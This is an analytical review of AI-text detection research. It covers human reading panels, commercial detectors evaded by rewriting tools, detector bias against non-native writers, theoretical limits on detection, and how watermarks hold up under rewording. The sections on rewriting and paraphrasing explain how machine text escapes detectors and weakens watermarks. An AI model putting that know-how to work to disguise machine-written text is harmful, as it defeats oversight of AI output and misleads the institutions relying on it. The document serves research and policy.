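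The panel's vote was much more reliable than its individual readers. One reader caught none of the machine-written articles in the hardest set, and another wrongly flagged 23% of the human-written articles in that set. Four people with little experience using models for writing did no better than chance, yet were nearly as confident as the panel's readers. A teacher's confidence about an essay therefore does not make their judgment as reliable as the panel's vote.

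Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, so a panel of five costs about $10 per text. A university could afford that for a disputed case but not for every essay. The readers were also native English speakers judging professionally edited journalism, and nobody has shown that they would be as fair to a student who writes formal English as a second language.

### What a determined evader can still do

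*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* provides the strongest evidence against commercial detectors. The study used a model to produce three new versions of each of 642 published abstracts, some by revising the abstract and others by writing a new one from the article. Before these versions were rewritten to evade detection, Pangram missed 14% to 19% of them and GPTZero missed 38% to 44%. After one commercial tool rewrote them, each detector missed at least 96%.

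This is almost the reverse of what Jabarian and Imas found for Pangram, and the choice of rewording tool may explain much of the difference. Jabarian and Imas used a tool from the tier that Masrour and colleagues had used for training. The abstracts study used one from the bottom tier, which Masrour and colleagues had left out because it led to false accusations. If Pangram's later versions also left out that tier, the detector would do well against tools it had trained on and badly against others. But Pangram's training data may have changed since, and so may the tools. The texts also differed, since Jabarian and Imas used no scientific abstracts.

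Wang, Zhu and Chen analysed a public leaderboard from October 2026, on which seven commercial detectors score the output of 11 rewriting tools. The average score for human authorship ranged from 0.13 to 0.96 across the tools. The lowest score went to the tool that had evaded both detectors in the abstracts study, published two months earlier. The detectors may have become better at catching it, or the difference may be due to the settings, the kind of text or the mix of detectors.

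Rewriting can damage a text's content. Wang, Zhu and Chen checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived, and each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wordings, but without them the range was still 11% to 58%. An automated checker made these judgements, and a minority of its findings were wrong. The abstracts study didn't check whether rewriting preserved the scientific meaning, so some of the texts that escaped detection may have been useless as abstracts.

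But a careful person could correct such mistakes by hand, and tools that evaded detection better weren't reliably less accurate. Someone who can run the same detector can also keep trying. If a quarter of imitations pass and each draft has an independent chance, it takes four drafts on average to get one that passes. None of these studies tested a person who tries several methods, checks the results and edits what remains. They show that commercial detectors are good at catching people who submit a chatbot's text unedited and that some rewriting tools fail to evade them, but they give little reason to think that a persistent evader would be caught.

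### Products that change without notice

It is also hard to know how long these results will last, because, as Epoch AI points out, companies can update their detectors without telling anyone. Three studies from 2026 each tested a different version of Pangram: 3.0 in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, 3.2 in the abstracts study, and 3.3.2 at Epoch AI. According to *one pager brief on pangram labs*, a forum post from July 2026, the product now gives a percentage instead of a yes-or-no verdict, so the default false-positive rate in DAMAGE no longer describes what a customer sees.

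Outsiders disagree about how some commercial detectors work. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and how much perplexity varies across a text, while the peer-review study calls it a neural classifier trained end to end on human and machine writing. If GPTZero has switched from the first method to the second, older findings about its errors may not apply.

Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing arms race between detectors, language models and rewriting tools. They recommend regular public audits, similar to the stress tests regulators run on banks, so that institutions can reset their thresholds. Until such audits exist, a school can't be sure that a published error rate applies to the detector version that flagged a student's essay. That version may no longer be available to test by the time the student appeals.

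## Are detectors still biased against non-native writers?

Some detectors still flag non-native writers more often than native ones, but the gap is usually much smaller than the 56 percentage points that Liang and colleagues measured in 2023. Other detectors show no gap, or flag native writers slightly more often. The results vary partly because researchers have tested different groups of writers, detectors and thresholds.

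### Who counts as non-native

"Non-native" means something different in almost every study. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) and *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025), which draw on some of the same essays, both use the label that US schools give to pupils who are still learning English. Schools drop the label once a pupil's English is good enough, so the comparison group probably includes many pupils whose first language isn't English, which would make any gap between the groups look smaller.

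Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, classifies authors as native or non-native English speakers by the country of their institution, so a German researcher at a university in Ohio counts as native. Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, use a collection of essays by learners of English in Asia, with a small group of native speakers for comparison. Al Ali and colleagues study learners of Czech, and Park and colleagues study the customers of an English editing company.

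| Study | Non-native writers | Comparison group | Detectors | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stowe and colleagues | 10,664 essays by US pupils learning English | 31,079 essays by other US pupils | 16 public ones | Scores and errors, with the threshold set so that both error rates are equal |
| Basu and colleagues | About 4,000 essays by US pupils learning English | About 4,000 essays by other US pupils | 4 public ones | Share of human essays flagged at the default threshold |
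| Li and Wan | 2,496 learners in Asia | 73 native speakers | 9 public ones | Accuracy on human and machine text together, at 5% false positives |
| Pratama | 36 abstracts from countries where English is neither official nor a majority language | 36 abstracts from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US | GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT | Share flagged, and scores after AI polishing |
| Al Ali and colleagues | 450 essays by learners of Czech and 29 by advanced learners | 450 essays by Czech schoolchildren and 29 by Czechs aged 16 to 18 | Two built for the study and one commercial | Share flagged |
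| Park and colleagues | 135,389 documents by customers of an editing company | None (the same documents after editing) | 13 public ones | Scores and share flagged at a fixed threshold |

### Learners in US schools

Stowe and colleagues made the largest direct comparison. They combined three collections of persuasive essays by pupils in grades 6 to 12 and ran them through ten detectors, or 16 counting different versions. They set each threshold where the share of human texts wrongly flagged equals the share of machine texts missed. This is much looser than a threshold that allows 1% false positives. Binoculars' results on their test set imply that it flagged about 12% of human essays.

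Twelve of the 16 detectors rated learners' essays as more machine-like on average than native speakers' essays. For nine of the 12, the two groups' average scores differed by less than 0.05. For the other three, they differed by between 0.13 and 0.18.

Learners may differ from other pupils in ways unrelated to language, so Stowe and colleagues used a regression to control for the writers' gender, race and economic status and the length and perplexity of their essays. Ten detectors still made significantly more errors on learners' essays, and two made significantly fewer. Length and predictable wording therefore don't explain the whole gap, although the study measured predictability with only one language model. Earlier research on the detector Ghostbuster had left length open as a possible cause.

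With more than 40,000 essays, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Stowe and colleagues therefore also estimated how much of the regression's explanatory power came from learner status, and treated 5% or more as meaningful. Learner status had a significant and meaningful effect for only four detectors, which the table lists below the three most accurate ones.

| Detector | AUROC | Gap against learners | Explanatory power from learner status |
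|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 0.994 | 0.001 | 0.04% |
| Glimpse | 0.948 | 0.047 | 0.9% |
| Binoculars | 0.907 | 0.010 | 0.5% |
| BiScope (essay version) | 0.805 | 0.016 | 5.3% |
| Ghostbuster | 0.667 | 0.143 | 6.5% |
| DeTeCtive (MAGE version) | 0.477 | 0.180 | 79% |
| ZipPy | 0.262 | 0.135 | 14.8% |

The three detectors with the largest gaps were poor at telling human essays from machine-written ones. ZipPy, which judges a text by how well it compresses, usually rated human essays as more machine-like than machine-written ones. This version of DeTeCtive did slightly worse than guessing. Across all 16 detectors, the more accurate ones tended to be less biased (a correlation of -0.49), though with so few detectors the correlation falls just short of conventional significance. A school that chose a detector for its accuracy on this kind of essay would probably also have avoided most of the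 bias.

Seven detectors were significantly more likely to flag essays by non-White learners, but only one was significantly more likely to flag essays by White learners. Sample size may explain part of this difference, since there were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and only 1,221 by White learners, and a smaller group needs a larger gap to reach significance. Most of the detectors also rated essays by Asian and Pacific Islander pupils as more machine-like than average, and essays by Black pupils as less machine-like than average.

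Stowe and colleagues also asked three expert readers to tell pupils' essays from continuations written by a model. The readers were right 45% to 53% of the time, about the same as guessing, and showed no significant bias against learners. All three were slightly more likely to suspect pupils who weren't learners. This is weak evidence that people are fairer than software. Each reader saw as few as 25 human essays from some groups, so only a gap of perhaps 20 or 30 percentage points would have been clear.

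### How the threshold changes the gap

Basu and colleagues, who work for the company behind the writing software Grammarly, found a clearer gap in similar essays. All four of their detectors flagged learners more often at their default thresholds. Desklib flagged 23% of learners' essays and 15% of other pupils'. The figures were 37% and 35% for RADAR, 83% and 77% for ZipPy, and 80% and 76% for a small classifier called E5. (The E5 figures are approximate, because the precision, recall and F1 given for the other pupils don't fit together.)

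Basu and colleagues report these results as recall. In their main results, recall is the share of human texts that a detector recognises as human, so low recall means more false accusations. The term usually means the share of machine texts that a detector catches. The rate of missed machine text doesn't seem to differ between the groups. Desklib caught 99% of the machine-written counterparts of both learners' and other pupils' essays.

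Desklib's gap was eight percentage points in this study and almost zero in Stowe and colleagues' study, although both used essays from the same collection. The threshold may explain much of the difference. At Stowe and colleagues' threshold, Desklib wrongly flagged only about 2% of the human essays in their test set, compared with the 15% to 23% that Basu and colleagues saw at the default setting. When a detector wrongly flags so few essays, any gap in percentage points is likely to be small. The two teams may also have run different versions of Desklib.

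Park and colleagues' false-positive rates, which ranged from 0% to 100% on the same documents, are an extreme example of what a badly placed threshold can do. To compare detectors with very different scores, they converted each score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. For log-likelihood, the conversion was

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(\ell+5)}}$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The result exceeds 0.5 whenever $\ell$ is above -5, which means a perplexity below about 148. The documents' average score of 0.98 corresponds to a perplexity of around 21, so nearly all of them were far past the threshold. Almost any fluent text would be, whoever wrote it. The detector's false-positive rate of 99.8% therefore reveals very little about non-native writing.

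Binoculars' 0.0% is doubtful for a similar reason. Park and colleagues' formula gives a higher machine score to a higher ratio, but in Hans and colleagues' published method, a *low* ratio indicates machine text. Unless Park and colleagues inverted the ratio first, their Binoculars scores are reversed. The average ratio would then have been about 0.91, just above the original threshold of 0.901, and Binoculars used normally might have flagged many of the documents.

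Li and Wan reproduce figures from the RAID benchmark that show how much changing the threshold alone can change a detector's false-positive rate. GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5, 21.0% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95. Fast-DetectGPT's rate fell from 23.2% at 0.5 to 1.7% at 0.95.

In their own experiment, Li and Wan avoid this problem by setting every detector to a 5% false-positive rate. They find that a writer's proficiency and language environment consistently affect accuracy. But they measure accuracy on human and machine texts together, and 92% of the texts were written by models told to write like learners or native speakers with particular backgrounds. A difference in accuracy could therefore come mostly from how well detectors catch machine text that imitates learners, so it isn't good evidence that real learners face more false accusations.

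### Why editing can't measure the gap between groups

Even with perfect thresholds, Park and colleagues couldn't have measured bias against non-native writers, because bias is a difference between two groups' false-positive rates and they had no documents by native writers. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2% of the unedited documents. It would be biased against non-native writers if it flagged 10% of comparable documents by native speakers, but against native speakers if it flagged 40%. The second case is plausible, since Smirnov found that some detectors often flag formal native prose.

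The edited versions can't substitute for native writing, because a native speaker corrected them but a non-native writer chose the content, the structure and most of the words. In the median document, the editor's deletions and additions together came to 17.5% of the original length in characters.

The study does show how detectors respond when the same document becomes more fluent. If non-native English raised detectors' scores, editing should have lowered them. Scores fell for MAGE, RADAR and BiScope, but rose for Fast-DetectGPT and the detectors that measure raw predictability. More editing generally had a larger effect. For example, MAGE's score fell by 0.03 in the least edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 in the most edited fifth.

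The rise in raw predictability makes sense because the editors were mostly correcting mistakes and awkward phrasing, which leaves a text more predictable. In a sample of 6,000 pairs, the ratio of different words to total words barely changed, from 0.407 to 0.412.

Park and colleagues argue that their before-and-after comparisons don't depend on the threshold. This is reasonable for the scores but wrong for the false-positive rates, because a detector that already flags every document can't flag more after editing. The paper also reports two different false-positive rates for RADAR on unedited documents from before ChatGPT, 88.3% in one set of results and 75.8% in another. The documents are more varied than "academic writing" suggests, since more than a third came through the company's service for admissions documents.

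### Predictable English and unpredictable Czech

The study by Al Ali and colleagues is the best evidence that the bias found in 2023 doesn't extend to every language. Learners' writing was more predictable than native schoolchildren's in English but less predictable in Czech, where learners' mistakes reduced predictability more than their small vocabulary increased it. The researchers found that grammatical errors made the tokens of the misspelt word less probable.

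Suppose that a native writer's essay has a log-perplexity of 3.0, that a learner's plainer vocabulary lowers this to 2.7, and that each mistake adds 8 to the negative log-probability of one token. Six mistakes per 100 tokens would raise the learner's average by 0.48 to 3.18, making the essay less predictable than the native writer's. Two mistakes per 100 tokens would raise it by only 0.16 to 2.86, so the learner's essay would still be more predictable. These numbers are invented, but they show how making fewer mistakes could make a learner's writing more predictable than a native writer's.

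Al Ali and colleagues then tested three detectors on Czech essays. They trained two themselves, a simple one on word counts and a neural classifier on newspapers, magazines and books. The third was Plagramme, a commercial product. The table shows the share of human essays that each flagged.

| Detector | Learners | Native schoolchildren | Advanced learners | Native writers aged 16 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
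| Word counts | 8.7% | 6.2% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| Neural classifier | 47.6% | 28.4% | 89.7% | 62.1% |
| Neural classifier, trained with random noise | 32.6% | 37.7% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% |

The neural classifier's strong apparent bias against learners came from a typographical difference between the two sets of essays. The schoolchildren's essays contained non-breaking spaces, which keep two words on the same line, and the classifier treated these as a sign of human writing. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the false-positive rate for schoolchildren rose from 28.4% to 57.6%, above the learners' rate. Unnoticed formatting differences could similarly distort any comparison of essays from different sources.

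Al Ali and colleagues conclude that none of the detectors was systematically biased against non-native writers of Czech. The evidence rules out a gap as large as the one found in 2023, but not a smaller one. Plagramme scored at most 100 essays from each group, so its rates of 2.0% and 1.0% differ by one essay. The advanced groups had 29 essays each, and most of those learners already spoke another Slavic language. The neural classifier also falsely flagged so many essays in every group that it is unsuitable for use on essays, whether or not it is biased.

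Plagramme was much less fair in English, where it flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. This is a large improvement on 2023, when even the best of the seven detectors flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, but there is still a clear gap in a current commercial product. The two groups of writers differed in age and task, so the gap might have little to do with being non-native.

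### Scholarly abstracts and commercial detectors

Pratama found no consistent gap between native and non-native writers in how often detectors flagged human-written abstracts. The 72 abstracts came from nine journals and dated from 2021 or earlier. GPTZero flagged none of them. ZeroGPT flagged 19% of the native abstracts and 14% of the non-native ones, while DetectGPT, a subscription website, flagged 28% of the native abstracts and 36% of the non-native ones. Of the 36 abstracts in each group, 16 were flagged by at least one of the three products. Because the groups were so small, GPTZero's true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 8% in either one.

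A gap between non-native and native writers appeared only after two language models had polished the abstracts for clarity. GPTZero then gave the non-native writers' abstracts an average score of 44.6%, compared with 30.7% for the native writers' abstracts. It rated 25% of the polished non-native abstracts as entirely machine-written, compared with 11% of the native ones. The other two products showed no significant difference.

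This result doesn't show bias in GPTZero as clearly as Pratama suggests. Its p-value of 0.036 wouldn't be significant after a standard correction for testing three products. The calculation also treats two polished versions of the same abstract as independent. A model may well change more words in a less fluent abstract, so a higher score could partly reflect a larger machine contribution. In Wang and colleagues' test of dermatology letters, polished letters were flagged at about the same rate whatever the writers' language background.

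Non-native researchers probably have more reason than native speakers to use a model to correct their English. If this polishing raises everyone's GPTZero score equally, the group that polishes more will still face more accusations.

Companies that sell detectors report very low error rates for learners of English. GPTZero says that its version 5.0 flags none of the 91 TOEFL essays. In the Pangram staff's study of rewriting tools, a detector trained with the company's standard method wrongly flagged 0.27% of a set of student essays, many of them by learners. Both companies have an interest in the result and chose the test themselves. Pangram's figure also combines learners with other students, so it suggests that the rate for learners was low but can't show whether that rate was higher than everyone else's.

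None of the studies in the table above tested Turnitin, the detector universities are most likely to have. Pratama recommends that future research test it. Until someone runs it on comparable essays by native and non-native students, universities will have little independent evidence about whether it is biased.

### Reviews that repeat the 2023 study

*The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, the 2026 review of medical education, appears to pool the results of six experimental studies. In these studies, detectors flagged between 50.2% and 61.3% of texts by non-native writers, with a median of 55.7%, compared with a median of 3.2% for native writers. From these figures, the reviewers calculate that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely as a native student to be falsely accused.

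The six studies are hard to find. The only experiment in the reference list that compares how detectors treat native and non-native writing is the 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, whose published average of 61.3% is also the top of the review's range. The other experiments listed under bias measure different things:

- how an automated system grades essays by learners of English
- how ChatGPT responds to different dialects
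- how easily machine-written essays can evade detectors

The review is also inconsistent about how many experiments it includes. It gives six in the main findings but three in the assessment of study quality.

The review therefore adds no identifiable evidence to the 2023 result, and a university that cited both would be counting the same experiment twice. As far as anyone can check, the review's estimate of 17 times rests on 91 essays that weren't written by medical students and on detectors from March 2023.

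Research papers can give a similar impression of wide agreement. Park and colleagues write that the bias appears across various datasets and cite three publications, including the 2023 study and a commentary about researchers who face false accusations.

### Where a gap is still likely

The risk of bias is greatest with weak public detectors. Some of these showed large gaps between native and non-native writers on American school essays, while the more accurate ones showed small gaps or almost none. Detectors that score raw predictability are more likely to wrongly flag a learner with a small vocabulary and few mistakes than one who makes many mistakes. Commercial detectors mostly do better, but Plagramme's results in English show that a low error rate in one setting doesn't guarantee fairness in another.

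Building a detector for one narrow purpose can also reduce bias against non-native writers, as it did for the detectors that Jiang and colleagues built only for Graduate Record Examination essays. That result doesn't apply to a general-purpose product that was not trained on a university's own assignments.

Nearly all the evidence that detectors are biased against non-native writers comes from English. Czech is the main counterexample, but its many word endings may make it unusual. Learners of a language with simpler grammar might make fewer mistakes that a language model scores as improbable, so detectors could show the same bias there as in English.

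A stricter threshold reduces the number of people harmed, but it doesn't necessarily make a detector fair. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of essays by native writers and 2% of essays by non-native writers. The gap is 1.5 percentage points, but non-native writers are four times as likely to be falsely accused. Reliably detecting that gap takes roughly 900 essays from each group, all written before ChatGPT or under supervision. Pratama had 36 per group, and Al Ali and colleagues ran at most 100 per group through Plagramme.

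## Is there a limit to what any detector can do?

Better engineering can reduce a detector's errors, but it can't remove them if people and machines write the same things, because then nothing in the text shows who wrote it. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved an upper limit on how well any detector can do, given how similar human and machine writing are. The proof is sound, but the limit hardly matters for text from a chatbot given a plain prompt, because that text is still so unlike human writing.

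### The bound

The proof uses total variation distance (TV), which measures how different two sources of text are. Machine and human texts may pass a yes-or-no test, such as whether a text contains a semicolon, at different rates. TV is the largest difference in rates that any such test could produce. It is 0 if both sources produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

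A detector with a fixed threshold is itself a yes-or-no test, so the gap between its detection rate (TPR) and its false-positive rate (FPR) can't exceed TV:

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le \mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{TV}$$

The limit on AUROC follows from this. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots a detector's detection rate against its false-positive rate as the threshold moves. Both rates run from 0 to 1, so the plot is a square with an area of 1. The inequality rules out a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length $1-\mathrm{TV}$, which leaves

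$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-\mathrm{TV})^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

When the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.5, the best possible AUROC looks good, but even the best possible detector would miss about half of the machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate. Catching 90% of them at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

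Sadasivan and colleagues point out that the "human" side can be any group of people, or one person. For a single group, the limit has the same form as Smirnov's inequality for formal writers but covers every detector that judges a text by its wording, not only those whose scores depend on typicality.

### What rewording does to the distance

Applying the same rewording process to human and machine text can't increase the distance between them. Any test that separates the reworded texts also works on the originals, since the tester can reword them before running it. This fits Shill and Nandi's finding that paraphrasing both kinds of text lowered the AUROC of all nine of their detectors.

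The rule limits only the best possible detector. An ordinary detector can still improve if the process removes something that was causing errors. For example, when Shill and Nandi removed invisible characters from texts, all nine detectors returned to their usual performance.

Rewording only the machine text can either reduce or increase its distance from human text. Suppose people phrase a sentence as A half the time and as B half the time, while a model chooses A 80% of the time and B 20%. A paraphraser that changes a quarter of the As to B reduces the distance, because the model's text is then 60% A. A paraphraser that replaces half of all the model's sentences with C, a phrasing people never use, increases it.

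| | A | B | C | Distance from human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 50% | 50% | 0% | – |
| Machine draft | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Draft after the first paraphraser | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Draft after the second paraphraser | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.50 |

The second paraphraser makes the machine text easier to detect because C is a sign that a machine wrote it. If people ran their own sentences through the same paraphraser, C would no longer be a sign of machine writing, and the distance would fall to 0.15, half its value before any rewording.

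One detector's failure on reworded text doesn't prove that the distance between human and machine text has become small, because another detector may still succeed. In one of Sadasivan and colleagues' own experiments, rewording GPT-2 news passages with a light paraphraser cut DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.598, not far above chance. But OpenAI's trained classifier still caught about 92% of the reworded passages at a 1% false-positive rate, so the distance was at least about 0.91.

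Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026), in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, prove that repeated rewriting, guided by samples of human prose, can bring the distance between machine and human text as close to zero as the rewriter likes. Their main result assumes that each sentence has a fixed list of acceptable phrasings. It also assumes that a language model's probabilities, adjusted by a single number, exactly describe how people choose among those phrasings. This second assumption is close to assuming that a model can already reproduce human writing.

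### More text from the same source

A small distance between single sentences can become a large one between long texts. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, made this their main reply to Sadasivan and colleagues. They proved that, if the distance for one sample is $\delta$, the best detector can reach an AUROC of $\epsilon$ with a number of independent samples on the order of

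$$n \approx \frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

Halving the distance therefore requires four times as many samples. With the constant from their proof, a $\delta$ of 0.1 and a target AUROC of 0.99 require about 530 sentences. The proof assumes that the best detector always reaches the highest AUROC the bound allows, which isn't true in general. Without that assumption, the same reasoning gives about 920 sentences, so the conclusion still holds.

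The proof works by counting. Suppose 60% of a model's sentences and 50% of people's sentences contain a comma, and each sentence is independent of the others. One sentence is almost useless to a detector, but as the text gets longer, the number of sentences with commas becomes a better guide to whether a model or a person wrote it.

| Sentences in the text | Flag the text if at least this many have a comma | Human texts flagged | Machine texts flagged |
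|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 100 | 62 | 1.0% | 38% |
| 400 | 224 | 0.9% | 95% |

Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document aren't independent, and that a teacher can't ask a student for several essays per assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent sentences, in which a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly each sentence depends on earlier ones on the same topic. They conclude that detection is still possible at any distance above zero. But for a long text on a single topic, their proof works only if $\rho$ is less than about half of $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the proof fails once $\rho$ reaches about 0.05, however long the text is.

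A bigger problem is that the formula ignores differences between people. It treats each sentence in a human text as if a different random person had written it. Suppose instead that half of all people use commas in 40% of their sentences and the other half in 60%. The average is still 50%, but the second group now uses commas exactly as often as the model. Any rule based on commas flags that group's texts as often as the model's, so keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% means catching at most 2% of machine texts. A 400-sentence essay is no better than a short one, because extra text only makes it clearer that the writer belongs to the second group.

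More text therefore helps most when the model's writing has patterns that no group of people shares, or when the detector can compare a text with the same person's earlier work. If a person writes like a model, a longer essay might even make a false accusation look more certain.

Real detectors tend to work better on longer texts. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the AUROC of OpenAI's classifiers and ZeroGPT rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages were still easier to detect. In Shill and Nandi's tests, cutting texts to 50 words lowered Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate from 72% to 32% at a 1% false-positive rate, though Binoculars' detection rate stayed about the same.

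Chakraborty and colleagues' most striking result is harder to accept. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 on one passage to 0.97 on two passages from the same kind of source. If the scores followed a bell curve, a second independent passage would raise 0.73 to only about 0.81. The researchers made the pairs from a limited set of passages, so some passages may have appeared in both the training and test data, which would inflate the result.

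### Information outside the text

The bound holds for detectors that see only the text. Krishna and colleagues called the proof "inapplicable" to their own method, which searches a provider's stored outputs, because that method doesn't depend on how well the model writes. Even if a model wrote exactly like a person, only the model's text would be in the provider's records, which give the detector evidence that the wording doesn't contain.

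A related dispute concerns the pseudorandom number generator that language models use to choose their words. This program produces a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed. According to Sadasivan and colleagues, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) argues that machine text is therefore extremely different from human text, because the model can produce only one output for each seed and a person would almost never write it. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that no practical program could use this difference without knowing the seed. They prove that the original bound still holds, apart from a negligible correction, for any detector that runs in a reasonable time.

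Their reply seems right for an outsider who has only the text. But a provider can watermark the text by using a secret key to influence the model's word choices, and Sadasivan and colleagues accept that the distance can then be large.

### Are models getting closer to human writing?

Sadasivan and colleagues' pessimism about the future depends on the assumption that more advanced models write more like people. They acknowledge that it is hard to test, because nobody can measure the probability of every possible text. They offer two pieces of evidence:

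- Small neural networks learned to imitate an artificial language, simple enough for the researchers to calculate the exact distance. Larger networks came closer.
- For the four sizes of GPT-2, the researchers sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced every token with its group's label. The estimated distance from human web text fell as the models grew.

The second test is weak because it replaces words with labels in both human and machine text, which can only hide differences between them. The full distance could have stayed the same or even grown. Both tests also used models trained only to predict text, whereas chatbots are further trained to give answers that people like.

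That further training may move them *away* from human writing. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, start from the fact that the answers people prefer from an assistant aren't necessarily the ones they would write themselves. If a model already matched human writing, standard preference training would aim for

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{human}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

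where $r(y)$ is how much people like answer $y$, and a smaller $\beta$ gives their preferences more weight. Suppose people write a brief answer 70% of the time and a thorough one 30% of the time, and training gives thorough answers four times the weight. The model will then aim to write thorough answers 63% of the time, a distance of 0.33 from the people it learned from.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on two fairly small models, using forum answers that people had written and voted on. Giving popular answers more weight in training made the models worse at predicting unseen human answers than weighting all answers equally. Favouring unpopular answers also made them worse, and assigning the same weights at random did at least as much harm. So unequal weighting alone moved the models away from human writing, even though people wrote all the training answers.

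Other comparisons of raw models with chatbots mostly give similar results. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) finds that a raw version of LLaMA 3.1 matched the range of human styles in English better than any other model tested. Shill and Nandi's detectors did worst on older raw models that chose words at random according to their probabilities, and got perfect scores only on text in which the model always took the most likely word. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports 97.33% accuracy on a raw model and 100% on some versions with further training, but it used only 600 texts for eight versions, so the difference may be due to a few texts.

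Detectors' successes also set a minimum for the distance, because TV must be at least the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. In Epoch AI's 2026 test, Pangram caught every plainly prompted passage from three recent models and flagged no human ones, which puts the distance for passages of that kind close to 1. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study of news by Vera-Jimenez and colleagues in which measurable features of the writing gave an AUROC of 0.988 or higher, which requires a distance of at least 0.84 under the bound. The plain output of chatbots has evidently not become hard to distinguish from human writing, even though models have become far more capable since 2023.

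The assumption is more plausible when someone deliberately makes a model write like people. Pangram's results on style imitations in the same test imply a distance of at least about 0.9 overall and 0.75 for scientific prose. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports a larger change in short social media posts. Detectors tuned to such posts were more than 99% accurate on those that standard versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote from a topic alone, but nearly 30 percentage points less accurate on those from a version of GPT-4o further trained on many human posts. Human judges' accuracy also fell, from 61% to 54%.

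If the test had equal numbers of human and machine posts, 70% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.4. If the distance were exactly 0.4, any detector with a 1% false-positive rate could catch at most 41% of machine posts when judging each post alone. The true distance could be larger, since a better detector might exist. A platform that can examine hundreds of posts from one account would probably do better.

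## Do watermarks and stored records survive rewording?

Rewording weakens watermarks a lot, although more text makes up for some of the loss. Searching a provider's stored outputs detects reworded text better than watermarks do, at least in tests with up to 15 million stored texts. Neither method relies on how human a text sounds, so neither has to penalise people who write predictably. But both work only if the model's provider takes part.

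### The favoured-word watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the scheme that most later studies use for comparison. Before the model picks each token, a secret function uses the previous token to split the vocabulary, seemingly at random, into favoured tokens and the rest. The program slightly raises the scores of the favoured tokens, and the model then chooses as usual. Because the split changes from token to token, no word is favoured everywhere and readers don't notice a pattern.

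The watermark has the most effect where several words would do equally well. After "Barack", the token "Obama" is so likely that a small bonus for other tokens changes almost nothing. This protects accuracy but leaves little of the watermark in very predictable passages.

To check a text, someone with the secret function recreates the split at each position and counts the favoured tokens. They don't need the model. If $G$ of $T$ tokens are favoured, and $\gamma$ is the share expected by chance, the test statistic is

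$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The score $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. Flagging only texts with $z$ above 4 gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. With that threshold, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of 200-token passages from a small model. Most of the passages they missed were predictable, typically text the model had memorised.

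A person who doesn't know which words a watermark favours should pick them only as often as chance predicts, however plain their English is. So a learner and a novelist should face the same false-positive rate. This follows from the mathematics, not from measurements, and the one exception is repetition. If "Obama" happens to be favoured after "Barack", an essay that uses the full name 20 times gains 20 favoured words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once.

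### Why rewording weakens the mark and length restores it

Suppose half the words in a text would be favoured by chance ($\gamma$ = 0.5), and a watermarked text of 200 words contains 140 favoured ones. (For simplicity, each word is one token.) Rewording then resets half of the words to chance. The 100 unaffected words still include about 70 favoured ones, but the other 100 now include about 50.

| Text | Words | Favoured words | Expected by chance | $z$ |
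|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 140 | 100 | 5.66 |
| Reworded | 200 | 120 | 100 | 2.83 |
| Reworded, four times as long | 800 | 480 | 400 | 5.66 |

Rewording halves the excess of favoured words, and it takes four times as much text to get back to the original $z$.

Detection depends heavily on the threshold. A detector set to a 1% false-positive rate ($z$ of about 2.33) would still catch around 70% of 200-word texts reworded like this, while one that required a $z$ above 4 would catch only about 11%.

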